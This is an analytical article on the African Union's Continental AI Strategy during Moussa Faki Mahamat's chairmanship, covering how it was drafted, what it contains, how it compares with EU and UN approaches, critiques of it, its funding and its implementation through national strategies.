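# Assessments and criticisms of the African Union's AI policy under Moussa Faki Mahamat, 2017–2025

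## What did the African Union do about AI while Faki led its Commission?

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states with headquarters in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Moussa Faki Mahamat, a former prime minister and foreign minister of Chad, chaired its Commission for two terms, from 14 March 2017 to 13 March 2025. Mahamoud Ali Youssouf of Djibouti succeeded him. The AU had no common policy on artificial intelligence (AI) when Faki took office. Ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, and by the time he left, researchers and campaigners had begun to argue over its worth. Most of them judge the AU as an institution and hardly mention Faki.

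### Who does what in the AU

The Assembly of heads of state and government takes the AU's most important decisions and elects the chairperson of the Commission. The Executive Council consists of member states' ministers, mostly foreign ministers. The Commission, the AU's secretariat, drafts policy and follows it up. Its chairperson is the AU's chief executive and legal representative and answers to the Executive Council. The development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, runs programmes in member states and describes itself in its 2025 AI roadmap as the AU's "technical implementation arm". It is separate from the Commission, and for about two years both worked on AI policy.

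The AU can bind member states through a treaty, but only those that ratify it. One example is the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, which the AU adopted in 2014 but which did not enter into force until June 2023. The AI strategy is not a treaty. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) explains that a strategy is a long-term plan that creates no legal duties until someone turns it into legislation. The paper also reports that when the Executive Council endorsed the AI strategy, it "requested" member states to support the strategy and a companion document on digital policy, to have their diplomats argue for the companion document at the United Nations (UN), and to promote the strategy in global talks on AI. These requests are not legally binding.

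In his farewell address to the Assembly in February 2025, *Allocution du Président de la Commission de l'Union africaine*, Faki Mahamat (2025) complained that the decisions of the Peace and Security Council, the AU's standing body on conflict, were often not carried out. If governments can ignore those decisions, which have more formal weight, a document that only contains requests depends entirely on their goodwill.

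### From a request in Egypt to a strategy in Accra

The AU mentioned AI in its texts well before it had a policy on it. Turobov (2025), writing for the Bennett School at Cambridge, examined 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. He found that the AU used AI to express a political vision, and asserted an African approach to AI before the continent had the electricity and infrastructure to sustain one.

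The first request for a common position came in October 2019, when communications ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt. Egypt's minister, Amr Talaat, called for a group of African experts on AI, according to the African Union's report of the meeting. The African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019) took up the idea and asked member states to set up a working group. The group was to study a common African stance, a framework for building skills, and a think tank that would recommend joint projects.

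The same declaration backed the Digital Transformation Strategy for 2020–2030, the AU's general plan for the digital economy, and directed the Commission to find resources for it and to write a data policy framework. It gave the Commission no task on AI. In 2019, then, the Commission was responsible for digitalisation in general, and AI was a matter for member states, led by Egypt.

Sources disagree about when the working group first met. DataGuidance's *AU AI Working Group holds first session* puts the first session in Cairo on 3–4 December 2019, while Yilma and Wodajo give February 2021. They are probably counting different meetings as the first. Intelligent CIO Africa's *Egypt hosts second meeting of African AI Working Group* describes the Cairo gathering as a consultative meeting and the online session of February 2021 as the first meeting. The group produced a paper on Africa's priority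 areas in AI. Yilma and Wodajo write that little was heard of it after that.

News emerged in May 2022 that AUDA-NEPAD was drafting a continental AI strategy with the AU's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, a group of experts whom Faki's predecessor, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, had appointed in December 2016. Yilma and Wodajo could not establish whether this was part of the process that began in Sharm El Sheikh or a separate process running alongside it. The work led to AUDA-NEPAD's white paper *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024), which is dated June 2023 inside and April 2024 on its published page. Among its many proposals was an African AI research institute, and parts of the text refer to the paper as the "Continental Strategy".

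It did not become the strategy. The Executive Council endorsed a conceptual framework for AI and told the Commission to speed up work on a continental strategy, at a session dated 14–15 February 2024 in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024). The notice for the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024) records this instruction and adds that the Commission set up a working group of member states and pan-African organisations. It does not mention the Egyptian-chaired group, and how the two groups relate is unclear.

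The Commission then held online consultations from 19 to 24 April, accepted written comments until 25 April, and had a draft ready for validation by May. Ministers of communications approved the text at a virtual meeting on 11–13 June and called for a continental AI summit, according to Media Rights Agenda's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark AI Strategy, Digital Compact to Boost Development*. The Executive Council met in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July. On the second day, Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, said the Council had approved the strategy the day before, according to CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024). The endorsement came five months after the Council's instruction. In the more than four years before that, the states' working group had produced a position paper. Some critics think the final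 stage was too hurried.

In June 2024 the Peace and Security Council held its first meeting on AI and called for an advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance. According to a statement by Faki's successor, the group did not meet until March 2025. In February 2025, alongside Faki's farewell summit, AUDA-NEPAD released its roadmap for 2025–2030. AUDA-NEPAD says the roadmap complements the strategy by turning high-level policy into steps, with governance structures and pilot projects due by 2027 and wider adoption by 2030. Yilma and Wodajo, however, find that it offers only high-level recommendations on governance.

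### What the strategy contains

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) groups fifteen action areas under five focus areas: using AI's benefits, dealing with its risks, building capabilities, cooperating within and beyond Africa, and raising investment.

| Theme | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | AI governance and regulation, regional and national |
| Benefits | Public sector; priority sectors such as farming, health and education; private companies; start-ups |
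| Capabilities | Data and computing; information integrity and media literacy; skills; research |
| Risks | Ethical principles; technical standards for safety and security |
| Investment | Public and private investment |
| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa; participation in global AI governance; partnerships with other regions |

Eight of the strategy's fifteen headings concern adopting AI or building the means to do so. Two concern risk directly, or three if governance counts. This tally doesn't measure the quality of the text under each heading, but it fits the strategy's description of itself as "development-oriented".

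The Commission has the longest list of tasks in the document. It is to write a five-year implementation plan that allows for the large differences between member states, commission African-led research on AI's risks, and make an inventory of the continent's research centres. It is also to hold an annual conference on AI safety and security, set up an expert group on peace and security, and find new ways to pay for AI research and skills.

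Member states are to write national AI strategies, declare AI a national priority, raise money at home, and train and retain specialists. They are also to develop regulation that can handle the safety and security problems of advanced systems. Governments therefore do the regulating, while the Commission mostly plans, convenes and raises funds.

The strategy asks companies to invest in AI applications and to support African datasets, computing, skills and research. It makes much the same requests of donors, or "development partners", asking them to help apply AI to farming, health, education and climate adaptation, and to help states build the data, computing and skills they lack. It attaches no sums and almost no deadlines to these requests. An OECD entry on the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) gives the implementation period as 2025–2030.

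### Faki's own part

Faki's Commission produced the AI policy, but the documents suggest that Abou-Zeid led the work. She wrote the strategy's foreword, and its acknowledgements credit her "leadership and guidance". They also name three officials under her: Kamugisha Kazaura, her director of infrastructure and energy; Waleed Hamdi, who headed the information society division; and Souhila Amazouz, the digital policy officer who coordinated the Commission's team. Neither the foreword nor the acknowledgements section mentions Faki. Abou-Zeid also opened the ministers' meeting in June and spoke to the press in Accra.

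Faki's public statements on AI are few and short. In his preface to the African Union's *African Digital Compact* (2024), which the Council endorsed with the strategy, he urged African countries to coordinate their positions on digital policy and AI governance and to speak "with a unified voice". Abou-Zeid provided overall guidance for even this document, according to its acknowledgements. In his address to the Accra session, *Speech of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat Chairperson of the African Union Commission* (2024), Faki discussed AI briefly near the end, between a centre for inclusive markets in Tunisia and an appeal for more spending on sport. He presented the strategy mainly as material for the coming UN negotiations.

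His farewell address is more telling because he meant it as an account of his eight years in office. He covered topics including health, education, mining, farming, trade and peacekeeping. He mentioned AI once, in a sentence on education, as a new field of competition between countries, but not the strategy, which the Council had endorsed seven months earlier.

On 20 March 2025, a week after Faki left office, his successor went further than he had by devoting a whole statement to AI and peace (African Union, 2025).

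Faki may still have been involved, since a chairperson can help a policy advance or settle a dispute between departments without mentioning it in speeches. In his farewell address, he recalled a letter to heads of state in which he had objected to the shrinking of the chairperson's power of initiative. The safest reading is that he was formally responsible for the Commission that wrote the strategy and endorsed the push for a common African position, while Abou-Zeid and her department led the work. Criticism of the strategy is therefore criticism of the AU, and of him only as the Commission's formal head.

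### Who is doing the assessing

Some people who write about the strategy helped to write it. Its acknowledgements list more than forty contributors, most of them officials of AU bodies, regional organisations, member states and UN agencies. Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams are listed at the end without affiliations.

Adams heads the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that published its own analysis, *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024), within six weeks of the endorsement. The analysis openly claims a "pivotal role" for the centre in shaping the strategy and says that Adams and a colleague, Ayantola Alayande, were deeply involved in drafting and consultation, though the strategy's acknowledgements do not list Alayande. It praises the strategy as a milestone and as distinctly rights-driven, but also identifies gaps in international partnerships and data governance.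 The centre knows what the drafters were trying to do, but it is partly assessing its own work, so the gaps it concedes deserve more weight than its praise.

Bonyo founded The Lawyers Hub, a digital law and policy organisation in Nairobi. According to iAfrica (2026), it has since produced a report with France's public development finance institution on relations between Africa and Europe in AI governance. The same caution applies to anything in that report about the strategy's merits. It also applies to UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which had several staff among the contributors. In May, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) thanked UNESCO for technical and financial support, but the July version thanks it only for technical support.

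AUDA-NEPAD had its own group of experts. One was Chinasa Okolo, listed at Cornell University in the white paper and at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in the later roadmap. Three people from AUDA-NEPAD contributed to the strategy, but nobody named in its acknowledgements is also listed as an author of the white paper. Different people therefore wrote the two texts, and those who worked on one did not necessarily have a stake in the other.

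Other assessors, including Turobov, appear in neither list. Kinfe Yilma, who teaches law at Leeds, and Kebene Wodajo, who works at ETH Zurich, wrote an article introducing a journal's special section on African AI governance. Melody Musoni works at ECDPM, a European think tank on relations with Africa. She wrote *Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024* (Musoni 2024) in January 2024, before the Commission had put its draft strategy out for consultation, so the paper is best read as a record of what a well-informed observer hoped the strategy would do. *Towards an Inclusive Digital Future*, from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, examines whether the UN's digital agreement suits Africa and argues that it needs to work together with the AU's strategy to have any effect there.

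## What was the strategy for, and how does it compare with EU and UN approaches?

Researchers disagree about what the AU wanted the Continental AI Strategy to do. Some think the AU wrote it mainly for negotiations at the UN. Others see it as an attempt to attract money and institutions that Africa lacks, or as a way for African governments to agree on positions before global talks. Member states have final responsibility under the strategy and are to "domesticate" it by writing and carrying out national AI strategies.

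### Why the AU wrote it

Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the AU's overarching aim was to contribute to a global framework, and that the strategy can hardly count as an instrument for governing AI in Africa. They base this on timing and on what AU leaders said. The AU Commission held online consultations in April 2024, the same month the UN released a first draft of the Global Digital Compact, its agreement on digital policy. UN member states adopted the compact that September. Between the draft and its adoption, Faki Mahamat (2024), in *Speech of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat*, told ministers in Accra that the AI strategy and the African Digital Compact would serve as "advocacy instruments" for the common African position in the UN talks. He added that some uses of AI can contradict accepted ethical principles, and that this was a sensitive matter for African "cultures, beliefs and values".

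Faki's speech is good evidence that the AU meant to use the strategy in New York, but weaker evidence that the AU wrote it for that purpose. He was briefing ministers on the coming UN summit, so he naturally described the documents by their use there. In February 2024 the Executive Council had asked for a strategy that would help transform African economies and societies while managing AI's risks. In its requests to states that July, the Council tied only the African Digital Compact directly to the UN negotiations. The strategy's timetable doesn't fit a negotiating paper either, because implementation was to start only after the UN had finished its compact, with a review in 2027. The UN talks do help to explain why the AU finished the strategy in July 2024, after years of delay.

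In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) examines 99 documents. Apart from the strategy and a handful of directives, most are broader digital policies or communiqués. In 2017 the AU claimed that robotics and artificial general intelligence would integrate all industries, but by 2024 it was making plans for particular sectors. Throughout, it admits severe shortages: about 590 million Africans have no electricity, and nearly 300 million live more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable broadband connection. Turobov argues that the AU treats these shortages as a reason to act, and writes plans and declarations to mobilise resources and build institutions. It similarly expects start-ups to create the jobs that governments cannot.

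The passage on domestication supports him. The strategy acknowledges that member states differ widely in electricity, broadband, computing and skills, yet it asks every state for a national strategy and promises support adapted to each. But documents can show only that the AU hoped to attract resources this way. Turobov warns that the AU's ambitions may go too far beyond what institutions can deliver, and he considers the strategy's early targets the decisive test.

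A third account responds to the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that the United States shapes digital rules through its companies, China through the state and industry, and the EU through regulation. This leaves other countries mainly as recipients of those rules. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) argues that this view overlooks where priorities originate. She treats the strategy, along with AU texts on data, cybersecurity and freedom of expression, as an example of how African states can coordinate their positions before the final stages of international negotiations.

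Parts of the strategy match this closely. It objects that most meetings on AI take place in rich countries, where travel is expensive, and that African delegates often lack technical support. It proposes a coordination mechanism run by the Commission and workshops where Africans would agree on common positions before major events. However, the strategy came late for the Global Digital Compact, three months after the first draft and two months before adoption. It had a better chance of influencing later talks, such as the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

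Most of the text, though, is a framework for national policy, and it is unclear what domesticating it would involve. Domesticating an international agreement usually means passing laws that give effect to it. Yilma and Wodajo point out that the strategy seems to require only a national plan, although other pages call for new or amended laws. Under the governance chapter, governments should apply and amend their laws on data protection, consumer rights and competition, look for legal gaps such as the rights of platform workers, and set up independent bodies that can enforce standards and offer redress. A government could therefore publish a plan and declare the strategy domesticated without taking most of these steps.

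### From strategy to law

The EU also began with a strategy. In April 2018 the European Commission published a policy paper on AI that proposed ethics guidelines, and in December it published a coordinated plan that raised possible gaps in safety and liability law. An expert group completed the guidelines in 2019. Yilma and Wodajo trace the EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, to the coordinated plan. Several EU governments had national strategies before the EU had one, just as several African governments did before the AU.

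The EU took six years to move from a strategy to a law, so the AU's lack of a law in 2024 does not by itself mean that it had stopped at a strategy. The larger difference is that the EU can pass laws that bind all its members, while the AU cannot. The European Commission also signalled early that it might legislate, and Yilma and Wodajo find no comparable path to legislation in the AU's strategy.

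The African Union's AI strategy does not propose a treaty, but it plans to develop "AI regulation and legislation models" that member states can adapt. These would be close to a model law, though the strategy does not specify who will draft them or by when. It also proposes ethics guidelines for Africa, an advisory board, and a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build large new AI systems. Research groups would not have to apply to the ethics board unless a law required it.

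Okolo and Raji (2026) are more hopeful. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, they describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument. That instrument is a prediction about what the AU might do next. The closest proposal in the strategy is a regional instrument on sharing data across borders.

Okolo and Raji also contrast the AU's treatment of risk with the EU's. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), bans those in the top level, and sets requirements for others. The AU sorts risks by the kind of harm, listing environmental damage, system-level risks such as bias and loss of privacy, structural risks such as unemployment and unequal access, and risks to African values. Okolo and Raji see this as an African-centred approach that responds to the continent's history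 of pollution from mining and oil.

The AU and EU schemes have different priorities, but a state could use both. The AU's list can help a government decide which risks to worry about, while the EU's levels determine what a company must do. For instance, a state could treat a system that threatens water supplies as high-risk. The AU itself recommends "risk-based" regulation, so its strategy is hardly an alternative to the European method.

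### Where African lawmakers look

Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, scholars of technology law and policy, found in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that Kenya and Ethiopia had tabled draft laws, while Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria were considering legislation.

| Country | Main features of the proposals | Position in June 2026 | Source for the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Bans some systems, follows the EU's risk-based approach, provides criminal penalties | Draft law tabled | Yilma and Wodajo |
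| Kenya | Follows the EU's risk-based approach, creates an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee | Bill tabled | allAfrica |
| Morocco | Creates a regulatory agency | Under consideration | Yilma and Wodajo |
| Nigeria | Sets ethical principles and penalties, without the EU's risk levels | Under consideration; four merged bills passed a second reading in December 2024 | Okolo and Raji |

The two most advanced proposals therefore follow Europe. One explanation is the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules become standards for countries and companies elsewhere. The Ugandan civic-technology organisation Pollicy (2025) uses it to explain why African national strategies resemble one another. Yilma and Wodajo add that the AU gave its members no clear alternative. They see a precedent in the Malabo Convention, which most states were slow to ratify while modelling their own data protection and cybercrime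 laws on European texts.

Yilma and Mutung'u object to the European approach because it presupposes well-resourced regulators and citizens able to use their rights, not because they consider it wrong in itself. Many African countries have data protection laws but no working authority to enforce them, and an AI law could also go unenforced. Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska give an example in the journal issue that Yilma and Wodajo introduce. Worldcoin, a biometric identity project, breached Kenya's data protection act several times, and they found that the authorities had difficulty enforcing the rules on processing and deleting data.

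Ethiopia's bill shows a different problem with partial copying. It adopts the EU's approach to risk but gives regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute, which also has a mandate to develop and sell AI products and so may compete with the companies it would regulate.

Vellum's *The AI Scramble* reports disagreement in Kenya over whether to adopt a centralised system of risk levels like the EU's or something more flexible. East African states may get regional guidance before national laws. Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a draft AI strategy for the Community was before ministers in November 2026.

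### What Africa got from the UN

The Global Digital Compact covers many subjects besides AI. Its main commitments on AI were to create two non-regulatory institutions: an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

It is hard to find a distinctly African demand in this outcome. The AU's strategy calls for more inclusive global governance that gives African countries more say, and a dialogue among all UN members partly meets this demand. But many countries outside Africa also wanted a larger role, so this does not show that the AU had any influence. Yilma and Wodajo think the compact left hardly any room for African values or for a vaguely worded common position. They infer this from the result without comparing the compact's drafts with African proposals, so the AU may have influenced details they did not examine.

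The UN's influence on the AU is easier to see than the reverse. In April 2025, a month after Faki left office, the AU and almost all its member states signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in the panel, since the UN had already agreed to create one with largely similar tasks.

African organisations have since asked the UN for more. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* proposes a global fund for computing power in poorer countries and a global convention on AI and "human and peoples' rights", a phrase from the AU's human rights charter. The centre's staff helped to draft the AU strategy. The UN's panel and dialogue could recommend these measures, but they are not themselves a convention or a fund.

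### Imitation or an African approach?

The legal scholar Jake Effoduh makes the sharpest criticism of the AU's originality. According to Yilma and Wodajo's summary of his article in the same journal issue, he accuses African governments and regional bodies of "normative mimicry", in which they adopt foreign rules and ideas, depend on foreign institutions, and so lose freedom to make their own policy. He draws on Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school that studies how international law preserves colonial inequalities. In *TWAILing AI Governance*, Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025) apply TWAIL to AI technology and argue that the dominance of English-language models and the exclusion of poorer countries from policy debates mirror colonial rule.

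One sentence in the strategy seems to prove Effoduh's point. It says that African governance will consider good practice from around the world, and its three examples are the EU AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a UK "Artificial Intelligence Regulation". Yilma and Wodajo observe that Canada had not enacted its bill and that the UK had not formally introduced any such regulation, which left the EU's as the only one of the three in force. They also mention a meeting in March 2024 at which AU officials and drafters of the strategy exchanged ideas with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The meeting is poor evidence of copying, since most governments consult others before they write policy.

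Turobov seems to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that AU documents consistently reject imported ethics and "mimicry". In 2018 the AU proposed a Pan-African charter on ethical AI, and in 2022 a declaration by cybersecurity experts called for Africans to develop their own philosophy and ethics of AI. The two findings are largely compatible, because Turobov describes what the AU professes while Effoduh judges the rules that African institutions adopt, and an organisation can reject imitation in its declarations but still borrow heavily when it writes policy.

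George Ogoh, Damien Eke and Bernd Stahl examined policy documents from six North African countries and found growing alignment with Europe and North America, but a mismatch with the AU strategy's seemingly Africa-centred approach. On this evidence, the AU strategy is less imitative than the national policies it is supposed to guide. The mismatch does not prove that governments ignored the AU, because some, including Egypt and Algeria, had adopted their strategies years before the AU did.

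Nanjala Nyabola judges the AU by a more demanding standard. She criticises superficial uses of African philosophies such as Ubuntu, in which people are understood through their relations with others, and wants policy to rest on African ideas of personhood and of humans' dependence on nature. The strategy's summary is open to this criticism because it explains Ubuntu in a single clause, as respect for the community over the individual. She still thinks the strategy is heading in the right direction, at least in its ethical demands.

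These critics did not reach their views wholly independently. Yilma and Wodajo chose the contributors, who discussed one another's drafts at a workshop in Zurich in June 2025, and the issue set out to look beyond the "hype" around African AI policy. Their agreement that Africa borrows too much therefore carries less weight than agreement among separate studies would. The texts themselves support the narrower criticism that the AU has not turned its own priorities, including local languages, cultural heritage and environmental damage, into legal rules that a member state could adopt in place of European ones.

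### A hurried and opaque process?

Yilma and Wodajo suspect that haste is partly to blame. They describe the strategy as largely the product of a few months between April and July 2024, and the process as rushed and opaque. This description leaves out the conceptual framework that communications ministers had approved in November 2023, which contained the strategy's key elements and which the Commission could build on.

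Still, the final text shows signs of haste. Its summary lists five focus areas, but the main chapter lists six. It misnames ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and, as noted above, cites a British regulation that did not exist. These are small mistakes that a slower review would probably have caught.

The consultation draft of May 2024 allows a closer check. The African Union changed the text in several ways before July:

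- The draft had no list of tasks for the Commission, governments, companies and donors in its summary. The final version does.
- A regional AI observatory became an advisory board with similar duties, including research and technical help for policymakers.
- The draft referred to good practice around the world without examples. The references to the EU, Canada and the UK are additions.
- The summary lost a reference to human rights due diligence, meaning checks for possible harm to people's rights, and no longer named ethnic minorities among the groups at risk of discrimination.
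- The draft wrongly stated that ministers in Sharm El Sheikh had asked the Commission to set up the working group on AI. The final version correctly says that they asked member states.

So the drafters changed the substance of the text as well as its wording. They added the reference to foreign laws, which critics cite as evidence of imitation, at this late stage. Comparing the versions does not show who asked for it, or whether the changes came from the public, officials or ministers.

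The charge of opacity is harder to settle. *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, by Akana and King'ori for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the AU adopted the strategy after consultations meant to broaden understanding of African needs. The process was more open than the word "opaque" suggests, since the AU names the four topics of the April sessions and the kinds of institution in its expert task force, and KICTANet, a Kenyan forum on digital policy, has posted the May draft online. However, the strategy does not say who spoke at the sessions, what they asked for or which requests the drafters refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the consultation made.

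## Was the strategy funded and carried out, and does it reduce reliance on foreign firms?

The AU endorsed the Continental AI Strategy without a budget. In the text, the AU undertakes to invest alongside its member states and to "work with all partners" to find money, technical help, data and knowledge, but it names no sum or contributor. It also plans to seek funding through a financing strategy, two forums on "Financing Responsible AI for Africa" between 2025 and 2030, and a regional fund that would pool development, private and philanthropic money, none of which commits any money.

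The AU's draft budget for 2025, the strategy's first year of implementation, capped member states' contributions at $200 million instead of the $250 million that the Executive Council had set in 2023. At the session that endorsed the strategy, Faki Mahamat told ministers he accepted that most governments were short of cash. But he warned that the cut would make the AU more dependent on its partners and leave its "very ambitious" policies out of line with what it could afford. He added that partners' funding was volatile and that they paid out less than they had promised. He also called it a "terrible paradox" that the AU kept creating entities without substantial measures to make them operational.

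Faki was talking about the AU's budget as a whole, and the last remark was about a fund for Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan. But his description also fits the AI strategy, which added a fund, a board and an expert group to the AU's plans without providing money for them. Faki deserves credit for identifying the problem, but this also means his Commission proposed the strategy knowing how little the AU could spend on it.

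The AU could not afford to finance AI development across the continent. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cites estimates that Africa needs more than $7 billion to make up its shortages of data, computing and skills. Kenya alone put the cost of its AI strategy at 152 billion shillings, or about $1.1 billion, over five years (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025, *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*). At the 2025 cap, member states' contributions to the AU would total $1 billion over five years, to cover everything they fund. The AU could have financed a small staff, a monitoring portal and technical advice for governments, but the strategy's resource section does not estimate the cost of these either.

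### What Phase 1 has produced

Phase 1 of the strategy covers 2025 and 2026, when the AU and its members are supposed to create governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money and train staff. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start only in 2028. Faki left office ten weeks into Phase 1, so most of its results are his successor's responsibility.

| Promised item | Date in the strategy | Public evidence by late 2026 |
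|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | None | The AU refers to it as already in use, but there seems to be no public copy |
| AI advisory board | 2025–2026 | No sign of an AU board; another organisation has created an Africa AI Council |
| Regional fund | None | A $60 billion fund announced in April 2025, without details five months later |
| Readiness index and monitoring portal | None | No sign of either |
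| Forums and workshops | From 2025 | Several high-level meetings |

The AU may have done more than it has published, so the gaps in the table are weak evidence that nothing exists. Only the advisory board, among the missing items, has a deadline at the end of 2026. The implementation plan matters more. The AU says it supports governments "through its five-year Implementation Plan" in *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*, a statement reposted on the EU-Africa Chamber's website. Outsiders cannot check the plan's costs or targets without a published text.

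Evidence of meetings is easier to find. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*, from the AU's infrastructure programme (AU-PIDA), describes a 2025 policy dialogue in Ethiopia that drew participants from over 40 African countries. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* reports that the Peace and Security Council took up AI again on 16 April 2026 and acknowledged the choice of Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's champion for AI and digital health. These meetings count as delivery because Phase 1 promised forums and workshops, but they are the cheapest part of the strategy.

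The biggest promise was a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, announced in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, the outcome of a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 3–4 April 2025. The declaration's backers included the AU, 49 countries and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments with companies and international bodies. They also affirmed the vision in the AU strategy, made commitments on seven subjects, including talent, data and investment, and announced the Africa AI Council. In September, Munga and Quansah wrote that details of the fund had yet to emerge. The $60 billion is only a target until contributors are named. It is 300 times what AU members were to contribute in 2025, so nearly all of it would have to come from elsewhere.

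The council has got further than the fund. Smart Africa's board formally established it in November 2025, according to a press release on allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs that board. The AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy sits on the board with heads of state, company representatives and donors, but the AU Commission does not run it. The council may do the work that the AU intended for its own advisory board. This would save money if the AU dropped its plan for that board, but if the AU went ahead with it, Faki's complaint about multiplying entities would apply again.

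Others have also begun to monitor AI policy in Africa. In 2026 a foundation called AAGI launched a tracker covering every AU member state and described it as the first open resource of its kind, according to Graphic Online's *New AI governance platform seeks to map Africa's digital future*. That description overstates its novelty, because the Carnegie Endowment already had a tracker that covered African AI strategies. But the foundation's director said the data was scattered across government websites and consultants' reports, the problem the AU's portal was meant to solve.

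### Six national strategies or seventeen?

The AU relies mainly on national strategies to put its policy into effect, and their number has grown. An annex to the AU strategy listed six in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Munga and Quansah counted twelve national strategies and three national policies in September 2025. The latest broad list, in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, shows that seventeen countries had adopted a strategy by April 2026, which is still less than a third of the AU's members.

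Other counts are lower. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* found at least eight adopted strategies and five in preparation. Some of the difference is due to the sources' dates, but they also disagree about what to count. A government may publish a draft, revise it, and then get cabinet approval, and any of these steps can be counted as adoption. Some lists include policies as well as strategies. The OECD's table lists Zimbabwe twice, under 2023 and 2026, and lists Lesotho both as an adopter and as a country still preparing its framework.

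| Country | Earliest date given | Latest date or status given |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 2019 (Kimumwe) | 2023 (African Union) |
| Algeria | 2021 (African Union) | December 2024 (Onunwa and Shehu) |
| Ghana | October 2022 (Kimumwe) | Cabinet approval in February 2026 (Just Security) |
| Zimbabwe | 2023 (OECD) | March 2026 (Just Security) |
| Mauritania | 2024 (OECD) | Still a draft in October 2025 (Onunwa and Shehu) |

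The number of countries with national AI strategies can also stall or fall short of expectations. *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that South Africa withdrew its draft policy in April 2026 and that the World Bank then left it off a map of economies with such strategies. Gabon was close to joining the list in November. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that officials and development partners had reviewed its draft.

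The difference between the AU's six and the OECD's seventeen cannot all be credited to the AU. The OECD dates eight of its seventeen to 2023 or earlier, and Ethiopia adopted its policy in June 2024, a month before the AU endorsed the continental strategy. Using only the OECD's dates, the number rose from nine to seventeen after the endorsement, rather than nearly tripling. Some of the later documents were also well under way by July 2024. Nigeria, for instance, held a four-day drafting workshop that April.

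The AU may have encouraged governments that adopted their AI strategies later. Zambia, which launched its strategy in November 2024, has tied its approach to the AU's agenda, according to Onunwa and Shehu. Showing stronger influence would require evidence that AU staff helped draft a national strategy, or that a government changed its text to fit the continental one. The AU's earlier data strategy gives reason to doubt such influence. Musoni, Karkare and Teevan (2024), in *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, found that national agendas were out of line with it and illustrated the difficulties with Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique.

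The Malabo Convention, which took nine years to take effect, is a more discouraging precedent. Kimumwe points out that it still has only 16 ratifications, while 40 African countries have data protection laws. The AI strategy needs no ratification, so it cannot stall in the same way. But African governments were much more willing to pass their own data laws than to bind themselves through the AU, and national AI strategies could likewise multiply without making the AU's strategy any more effective. The think tank ECDPM (2022) warned two years before the AI strategy that the AU and its members needed to move from adopting digital policies to carrying them out.

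### What governments have paid for

Onunwa and Shehu tried to measure how far governments had gone beyond publishing documents. They gave twenty countries a score out of 24, based on twelve criteria covering policy design, capacity to implement it (including budgets and projects), governance (law, ethics and monitoring), and engagement abroad. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest with 20, followed by Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa with 19, and Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia with 18. Over half of the twenty had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring to it.

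That general finding is more useful than the ranking. South Africa got 19 points for a draft framework but had no national policy a few months later. Lesotho's second draft earned the same 16 points as Rwanda's published policy. Egypt shared first place although its strategy had no clear budget lines and the country had no binding AI law. The index also gives credit for foreign investment in AI, so a country can raise its score by becoming more reliant on foreign companies.

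Onunwa and Shehu write that Kenya's government committed 152 billion shillings to its AI strategy. Kimumwe treats the figure as an estimate of costs, and he found no dedicated allocation in the 2026/27 national budget. The whole information and communications sector received 8.6 billion shillings, mainly for broadband, digital skills and online government services. Some of that spending will help AI, but the strategy would need about 30 billion shillings a year, more than three times the sector's total. Kenya is the exception in having costed its plan in such detail. Kimumwe finds that most African AI strategies contain no budget or estimate.

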